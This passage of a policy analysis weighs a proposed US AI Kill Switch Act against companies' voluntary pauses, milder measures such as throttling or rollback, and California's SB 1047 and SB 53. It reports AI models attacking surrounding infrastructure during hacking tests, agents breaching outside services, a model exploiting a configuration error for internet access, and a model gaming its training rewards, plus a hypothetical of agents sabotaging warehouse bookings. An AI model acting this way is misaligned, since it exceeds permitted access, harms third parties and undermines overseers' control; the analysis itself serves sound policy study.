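The company would have to carry out any government order, so these flaws are a good reason to test its controls. They also weaken any promise that a switch would be certain to work.

Models also differ in how readily they ignore limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs. Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did. OpenAI designed the test and was about to release Astra, so the result needs outside confirmation, but it suggests that more capable models will not necessarily be more likely to ignore limits.

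*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, argues that a mandated switch would itself be a danger because it would be a backdoor that attackers would want to exploit and defenders would have to guard. It predicts that the defenders would usually lose. The article concedes that the Clipper Chip is an imperfect analogy, since the chip's flaw threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas someone who hijacked an AI shutdown command would take a service offline. For a bank or a water system that relied on the model, that could be worse.

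Developers of hosted models already have commands to stop them, so the bill would mainly add the risk of a forged order. Someone impersonating the Department of Homeland Security might persuade a company to stop its model when that would do the most harm. A company could guard against this by confirming each order through a separate channel, which might take a few minutes.

Charlotte Wilson's objection that AI runs in too many places is weak for a single hosted model, but open-weight and foreign models leave a real gap in what a shutdown power could reach. The U.S. House of Representatives draft does not limit its duties to American companies, and it lets the Secretary of Homeland Security investigate abroad where the law allows. Still, a developer with no staff or assets in the United States could probably ignore both a shutdown order and the fines.

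How much this gap matters depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one and carry on. But an accident usually happens in one system, and stopping that system ends it no matter how many other models exist. A company whose agents are damaging a supplier's network by mistake has no reason to continue with another model. Most of the incidents the bill covers are accidents in this sense, so the power would suit its stated purpose better than it would suit fighting cybercrime.

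Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security argued in ITPro that a kill switch would help establish an "emergency baseline" for frontier developers, though it would not make AI secure by itself or address every risk. Supporters who make only this modest claim have a stronger argument than their opponents.

### Whether companies' own pauses are enough

If companies stop dangerous work without being told to, the government may not need the power to make them. The two leading developers gave critics some good examples of this in August and September 2026.

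After tracing the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use internet tools. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

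Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause, according to Nolan (2026). Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, and resumed on October 1.

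No official ordered any of these pauses. Critics can also cite cases where a company slowed down before anyone was hurt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back Astra because its own tests could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on another model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards.

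But harm had already occurred in the case that prompted the longest list of changes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face.

Supporters have a stronger argument about who decides when a pause ends. OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting its largest run and judged that it had met them, but had to stop again about three weeks later. Anthropic acknowledged that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff had misjudged the alert of June 27. Companies can also change their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it loosened a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate.

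Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause as a positive sign. In her view, the point is for companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that there was no guarantee they would, and said market pressure is one factor in how long such efforts last. It also listed several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI.

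Anthropic distinguished a company's decision to slow down from industry-wide restraint, which it said requires coordination with government and should be verifiable. This is a useful admission from a developer, but it concerns the pace of development and is not support for emergency shutdown orders.

Both sides can read too much into these pauses, because none of them took an existing product away from customers. Delaying a future model is expensive, but switching off a model that customers are paying for loses revenue the same day and breaks promises to thousands of businesses, so a company willing to do the first might hesitate over the second. The bill's order power is aimed at models already in use, where we have less evidence of voluntary restraint. Supporters also cannot assume that the bill would have brought any of the summer's pauses forward, because the incidents arose in tests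 or training, which the draft probably excludes.

Congress could make use of companies' willingness to act by requiring the Secretary to ask first, as the FDA must before ordering a food recall, and to issue an order only if the company refused or took too long. The wait could be as short as half an hour, judging by OpenAI's new internal procedure, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A delay of that length would do little harm in most emergencies, and a company as responsible as the critics describe would never receive an order. In the few cases where half an hour was too long, the Secretary would need authority to skip the request.

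The CyberScoop article proposes other alternatives: mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. All three could reduce the number of emergencies that call for a shutdown power, but they would not replace it. For example, a developer that expected to pay for the damage would have more reason to contain its agents, but a damages award years later would not stop agents already inside a bank's network. More red-teaming would also require better containment, since the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic began in security tests.

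### What happens when a model disappears

When a developer stops a hosted model, any software that depends on it receives an error instead of an answer. A chatbot on a shop's website stops replying. An agent halfway through a job stops there, perhaps after paying a supplier but before recording the payment. Employees can take over if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work.

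Moving to another company's model takes preparation. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a sudden government-ordered shutdown of a model could threaten business continuity unless a firm had a backup system ready to switch to another model. Instructions written for one model can produce different results with another, so a careful firm has to test the replacement before relying on it. If thousands of customers switch to the same company at once, that company may not have enough computing power to serve them.

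Small firms would probably suffer most. Guccione told ITPro that large companies have more money to spread across several models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. A shutdown could also disrupt public services. A county that uses a hosted model to translate calls to its health line could go back to human interpreters, but a caller who speaks a less common language might wait hours for one.

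Users who lose access to a model in a shutdown did nothing wrong, and for many of them the model was working normally. Their losses are the best reason to prefer a limited measure when one would work.

Throttling gives people time to notice harmful actions and undo them, but does not prevent those actions. Disabling one capability, such as running code or changing records on other computers, can stop the harm while leaving the model able to answer questions. Going back to an earlier version helps if an update introduced the fault. Anthropic did something similar during training in February, when it resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned a bad behavior. But an earlier version may have its own flaws, and some customers' software may depend on the newer one.

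Developers can also intervene in a single task. OpenAI said that its monitoring of Astra would automatically stop activity that might be unauthorized. A ChatGPT user might be asked to review the action before continuing, while a task sent through the API would stop. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Still, interrupting one honest customer by mistake does much less harm than interrupting all of them.

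### One incident, six measures

A developer updates its hosted model on a Monday. The model has 50,000 business and public customers, including the county with the health line and freight companies whose agents book unloading times at warehouses. On Tuesday morning, one freight company's agents start breaking into warehouses' booking systems and canceling competitors' slots. Deliveries of food and medicine begin to back up. Neither the developer nor the freight company intended this, so it is a loss of control, and the Secretary may issue an order.

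All the measures below are in the draft. The account suspension is in its list of capabilities that companies must have, and the others are in the graduated framework.

| Measure | Who is protected | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the freight company's accounts | Warehouses its agents are attacking | The freight company and the shops awaiting its trucks |
| Throttle every agent on the model | Warehouses, in part, because staff have time to restore bookings | Customers with agents, whose work slows down |
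| Disable agents' ability to change outside systems | Every warehouse | Customers whose agents book, buy or pay; the county keeps its translations |
| Return to last week's version | Every warehouse, if the update caused the fault | Everyone briefly, then customers who need the new features |
| Suspend the model | Every warehouse | All 50,000 customers, including the county |
| Shut the model down | Every warehouse, and anyone at risk from copies the developer runs internally | All 50,000 customers and the developer's own staff |

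The draft lists suspension and shutdown separately, with no explanation of the difference. The table is based on the assumption that a suspension stops customers' use, while a shutdown also stops the developer's.

The Secretary first has the developer suspend the freight company's accounts. That would be enough if the company had set up its agents badly, but an hour later a second freight company's agents do the same thing, so the fault must be more general. The developer throttles all agents, which lets warehouse staff restore some bookings, but cancellations keep coming. It then disables the agents' ability to change outside systems, and the attacks stop. By late afternoon its engineers have traced the fault to Monday's update. They restore last week's version and let the agents act again. The county's health line has kept its translations for almost the whole time, and nobody has needed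 the last two measures.

Milder measures can cost much less than a full shutdown, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has 50,000 customers who lose an average of $500 for every hour without it. Suspending it would cost $25 million an hour, and after four hours the losses would reach $100 million, the amount of economic damage that the bill treats as a covered incident. If a fifth of customers have agents that change outside systems, disabling only that ability would cost at most $5 million an hour. Now suppose attacks are costing warehouses and shops $10 million an hour and either measure would stop them. Disabling the ability would prevent more damage than it causes, but suspending the whole model would cost $25 million an hour to prevent $10 million in losses.

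The comparison could change if officials had no idea whether the restriction would hold, or saw signs that the agents were about to interfere with the refrigeration of medicines. Trying the mildest measure first would then risk other people's safety. It could be right to suspend the model at once and restore it in stages as engineers ruled out dangers, starting with services like the health line. The total harm from the suspension would depend on how quickly officials allowed each service to return, which the draft leaves to the Secretary.

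### What the bill says about milder measures

Rep. Ted Lieu's office said that the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework". Similarly, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill does not necessarily require a complete stop, and that the response would depend on the specific harm.

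The draft allows a graduated response but does not guarantee one. The Secretary need only consider the graduated framework when she makes rules. An order must be "proportionate", but she does not have to try a milder measure first or explain why one would fail.

This gap could matter greatly during the freight attacks. If the rules had left out the milder capabilities, the developer might never have built a quick way to disable one function or restore an earlier version. The Secretary would then have to choose between suspending accounts, which had already failed, and cutting off far more customers than necessary. A full stop might be the mildest *available* measure that worked, and so arguably proportionate, only because nobody had prepared a milder one.

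The draft's proportionality test is also too narrow. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the test does not mention the order's effect on customers. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when she writes the rules, but no clause requires her to consider it again before she gives an order. A court might decide that proportionality includes the effect on the county's callers, but the county could not ask for that ruling because only the company may seek review.

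Congress could fix most of this by requiring companies to build the milder capabilities and the Secretary to choose the least disruptive measure likely to work, taking customers' losses into account. Bhargava cautioned that building shutdown functions into AI systems is costly and burdensome, and more functions would cost more. But in the freight example, suspending the whole model for one day would cost its customers $600 million, so a developer could spend a lot on a reliable way to restore last week's version before the expense exceeded the losses it could prevent.

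## The innovation objection

Critics argue that a shutdown law would slow the development of AI even if officials never misused it. They make four separate claims:

- Compliance costs money, and small firms can least afford it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued this in a letter opposing SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.
- Investors and customers will avoid a product that the authorities can suddenly switch off. The same letter predicted less investment and warned that startups "may suddenly lose access" to models they rely on.
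- Foreign rivals will gain because the law does not bind them. Adam Thierer told Reason that "American law does not govern Chinese systems".
- Companies will do what the law requires and stop there. Thierer called the result "a sort of false baseline of safety".

One claim can fail while another holds. A switch that costs a developer almost nothing might still worry its customers, for example.

### SB 1047 and the meaning of "full shutdown"

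State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first large test of these arguments. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with a large amount of computing that cost more than $10 million.

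Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and, when carrying one out, consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure. Lieu's draft does not require companies to do either.

The definition of "full shutdown" changed several times. Supporters of open-source models complained that only closed models could meet the shutdown duty, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. They were right about the technology, since a developer cannot recall published weights. Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

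| Version of the bill | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer in a person's custody, control or possession |
| June 5 | The same, but only on computers held by the developer or a computing cluster's operator, and with an exception for models under a standard license open to anyone |
| Mid-June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives that the developer controlled |
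| August, as passed | Training, and any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled |

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz objected that the mid-June wording exempted derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, but not the original model. The wording was careless, but the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so downloaded copies were probably already exempt, and the final text made this clear.

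The mid-June version also let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In August Wiener deleted the explicit mention of that remedy and the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Judges could still have granted ordinary injunctions. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, presented the changes as a response to industry and open-source groups.

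The amendments did not win over the main opponents. A policy manager at Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company remained worried about innovation, "particularly on open source". OpenAI also resisted the bill, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a letter to Newsom, quoted by TechYes, that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

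### The veto and SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's scope and did not discuss its shutdown duty. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

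CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Newsom shared that concern, but his main criticism was that the bill left out small models that might be dangerous, whereas Andreessen Horowitz feared it would reach small developers. A bill rewritten to satisfy Newsom could have covered more startups.

A year later he signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has no shutdown duty. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, listed "No kill switch requirement" among the differences from SB 1047.

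In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed a middle course, which was to make developers disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled. Such a rule would have cost very little and given customers useful information. The final law does not list this disclosure among the required contents of a plan or a transparency report, though a company could describe its switch when it explains how it responds to incidents.

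The version of SB 53 under consideration that July did not require an off switch. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it anyway, and CalChamber opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. So for at least part of the industry, the off switch was not the main problem with SB 1047.

### Compliance costs and small firms

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it said many had raised more than that from investors. But a startup that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff and may train several models, so it may not have spent $100 million on computing for any one of them.

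The AI Kill Switch Act has a second threshold, based on revenue, that SB 1047 lacked. It would apply only to companies that take in at least $500 million a year from the technology, so a startup without sales would be exempt no matter how much it spent on training. At first, the bill would therefore spare small developers and burden their largest competitors.

The investors also worried that thresholds would go out of date. They cited export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. This is a good argument against thresholds set as a fixed number of calculations, such as the one in SB 53. Lieu's threshold is $100 million, so it would not come to cover cheap computing as hardware improves. Inflation would slowly lower its real value, to about $74 million in today's money after ten years at 3% a year. SB 1047 adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation, but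 Lieu's draft does not.

The Secretary's power to change the definitions every year is a much larger problem. Under SB 1047, an agency could have changed the number of calculations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. Andreessen Horowitz still complained of "unchecked discretion". Its complaint is stronger against the U.S. House draft, which lets the Secretary change both dollar thresholds.

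The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a better rule. If the attorney general concluded that developers with fewer resources posed a catastrophic risk, he had to propose a solution to the legislature and could not extend the law to them himself. Congress could similarly let the Secretary raise the thresholds without new legislation but require a new statute to lower them.

The cost of compliance is unclear. Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter calls the duties expensive but gives no figure, and Thierer gave Reason none either. If maintaining and testing a switch cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company the federal bill would cover and 25% for a company with $20 million in revenue. But the fear that this bill would impose such a cost on small firms is a prediction about what a future Secretary would do.

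Small firms that rent a model could pay indirectly. If the developer in this example passed on the whole $5 million, its prices would rise by about 1%. The fines could far exceed the cost of the switch. A company that failed to maintain the required capability for a full year could owe up to $730 million, more than the smallest covered company's revenue.

### Investors and customers

Andreessen Horowitz manages investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it knows what worries investors, but it also stands to lose money if regulation makes those companies less valuable. In its letter, the firm predicted that developers would leave California if SB 1047 passed. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test this prediction.

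The letter's best evidence was that Apple and Meta had announced they would hold back some AI products in Europe because of EU regulation. Companies sometimes withhold products from a market whose rules they dislike. But Apple's decision concerned the EU's competition law for large technology companies, and neither case involved a required off switch.

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is more relevant, because customers lost a product on a few hours' notice. It is good evidence that a sudden order can hurt customers, but it doesn't show how many left Anthropic afterward or whether investors demanded better terms. An analyst could find out by comparing contract renewals at Anthropic and its rivals before and after June. Even a clear drop in renewals would reflect a surprise order under export law, and customers might react less strongly to a shutdown power with published conditions.

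A rational investor's concern should depend on how often she expects a shutdown order. If she puts the chance of a 30-day shutdown at 1% a year, the expected annual loss for the smallest covered company is 1% of about $41 million, or $410,000, which is unlikely to stop her from investing. At 10%, the expected loss is $4.1 million a year, not counting customers who never return.

The draft's broad definitions matter commercially as well as legally. If a refund agent's $40 error can count as a covered incident, cautious investors cannot rule out an order in any given year. Requiring a minimum level of harm or danger would let them treat orders as rare, but they would still have to account for the risk of another export-control letter.

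### Foreign competitors

Thierer claims that American law does not govern Chinese systems. That is true of a Chinese company that serves only Chinese customers, but not of every Chinese system, because the draft is not limited to American companies.

Suppose a company in Shanghai spends $300 million on computing to train a model and earns $2 billion a year from it, including $100 million from Americans who use it over the internet. On paper, the company meets every test in the bill. If it has an office and bank accounts in California, a court could make it pay a fine. It would then have the same duties in the American market as OpenAI or Anthropic.

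A foreign developer with no presence in the United States could probably ignore the Secretary, and the draft does not let her order American internet companies to block its model. Congress addressed this problem with TikTok by forbidding American companies to distribute or host the app. A similar clause would put foreign and domestic developers on more equal terms, but it would also cut off American users from a foreign service and raise the same free speech questions as the TikTok law.

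The Shanghai company might instead publish its weights and let an American cloud provider run the model for customers. The provider could shut down its own copies, and the law would apply to the provider if it met the revenue test.

Some foreign models may escape the rules because they were cheap to train. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost less than $6 million at chip rental prices, excluding earlier research. Such a model would fall far below the $100 million threshold unless that research was very expensive. An American model trained as cheaply would escape too, so Newsom's complaint about size thresholds applies here, but China gains no particular advantage.

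The China argument is stronger in third countries. A Brazilian bank choosing between an American hosted model and a Chinese open-weight one may care much less about either developer's compliance costs than about the possibility that officials in Washington could have the American model switched off. Nobody could switch off a copy of the Chinese model on the bank's own servers. The June order, which was aimed at foreign users, gave such banks a concrete reason to worry.

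The same bank could download an American open-weight model, and a hosted Chinese service would expose it to decisions made in Beijing. Its fear is therefore more a reason to choose open-weight models in general than to choose Chinese ones. If most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the bank may still end up choosing a Chinese one.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2024 that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", citing a press report. Strong competition would make any lost sales matter more, but neither the letter nor Thierer gives an estimate of how many sales an off switch would lose.

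### The legal minimum

Thierer told Reason that regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" that every company tries to meet instead of "competing on safety". This is plausible, because a manager may find it hard to justify a larger safety budget once the lawyers have confirmed that the company complies.

The claim matters only if companies would otherwise do more. If a developer has never tested its off switch, a law that requires a test improves safety even if the developer does nothing more. But a developer that already tests its switch every week might treat a law requiring one test a year as an excuse to do less, which could slightly weaken its safety.

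Companies' behavior in 2026 counts against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, although SB 53, which was already in force, did not require them to. OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, although SB 53 and Lieu's draft would both allow 15 days for an incident they covered. Bad publicity may explain much of this, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Still, companies sometimes exceed a legal minimum when customers and the press are watching.

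Thierer's worry may apply more to SB 53 than to a shutdown law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow plans they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise little, whereas a law mandating a shutdown capability sets the same standard for everyone.

Lawmakers can also write a minimum standard that rises over time. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and to review their safety plans every year in light of "industry best practices", so an improvement at one company could have raised the legal standard for the others. Developers would have been less certain about what the law required, and uncertainty was one of Andreessen Horowitz's main complaints. The federal draft has the Secretary reissue her rule every year, so she could raise the standard but would not have to.

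### Aircraft, drugs and drones

Supporters reply that a shutdown law would speed AI up. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that brakes make cars go fast. He predicted that developers that can monitor and stop their agents will "ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets", and win customers that their competitors can't.

If he is right that a shutdown switch is so profitable, why do developers need a law to make them build one? One answer is that customers cannot easily inspect a switch, so a developer with a bad one can make the same promises as a developer with a good one. Another is that an accident at one company may frighten customers away from all of them. Both answers support requiring a tested switch, but only if the government tests it competently.

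The early history of American aviation gives Beall some support. Congress introduced pilot licensing and aircraft certification in 1926 at the request of industry leaders, who thought that people would not fly in large numbers until the government enforced safety standards. Air travel then grew quickly, though better aircraft and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic also helped.

Drug regulation is less encouraging. From 1962 manufacturers had to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers thought he blamed the law for too much of the decline, since new drugs had become rarer in other countries too. Even so, his work is a serious attempt to measure how much innovation a safety law prevents, and the debate over AI shutdowns so far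 lacks one.

Thierer's example was drones. Reason wrote that the United States had imposed years of approvals and paperwork on commercial drones, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer added that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa, but that in America "that's illegal".

The example is partly right. American businesses needed individual exemptions to fly drones until a general rule took effect in August 2016. Later that year the California company Zipline began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda. It built its early business abroad, as Thierer's argument would predict.

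But "illegal" is too strong, because in 2019 the FAA approved regular drone flights carrying medical samples, including blood, to a hospital in Raleigh, North Carolina. Those flights covered a short route under a special approval, far less than a national delivery network. Flight rules also don't fully explain China's lead. The Chinese company DJI grew large by selling drones to hobbyists, who could fly them in the United States without those exemptions. Its main American rival, 3D Robotics, stopped making consumer drones in 2016 after DJI undercut its prices.

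The most important difference between the drug and drone rules and the 2026 shutdown bills is that the rules made companies wait for permission before selling a product or flying. Neither Lieu's bill nor Kennedy's, as he described it, would require permission to release a model. The evidence from drugs and drones therefore applies better to proposals for licensing AI companies. A closer match to the capability mandate would be a rule that delivery drones must carry an emergency parachute. Zipline fitted parachutes to its aircraft, and they did not stop it from expanding.

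The power to order a shutdown most closely resembles the FAA's authority to ground a type of aircraft, which airlines and investors have lived with for decades. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX cost Boeing billions of dollars, but the Irish airline Ryanair ordered 75 more of the planes within weeks of the FAA lifting the grounding in November 2020. Customers can evidently return after a long grounding, perhaps partly because a regulator has checked the repair.

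AI developers may not be able to rely on this. An airline that wants a large new jet has two main manufacturers to choose from and may wait years for delivery, so it has strong reasons to forgive Boeing. A software company that loses access to an AI model can test a rival's within days and may not switch back.
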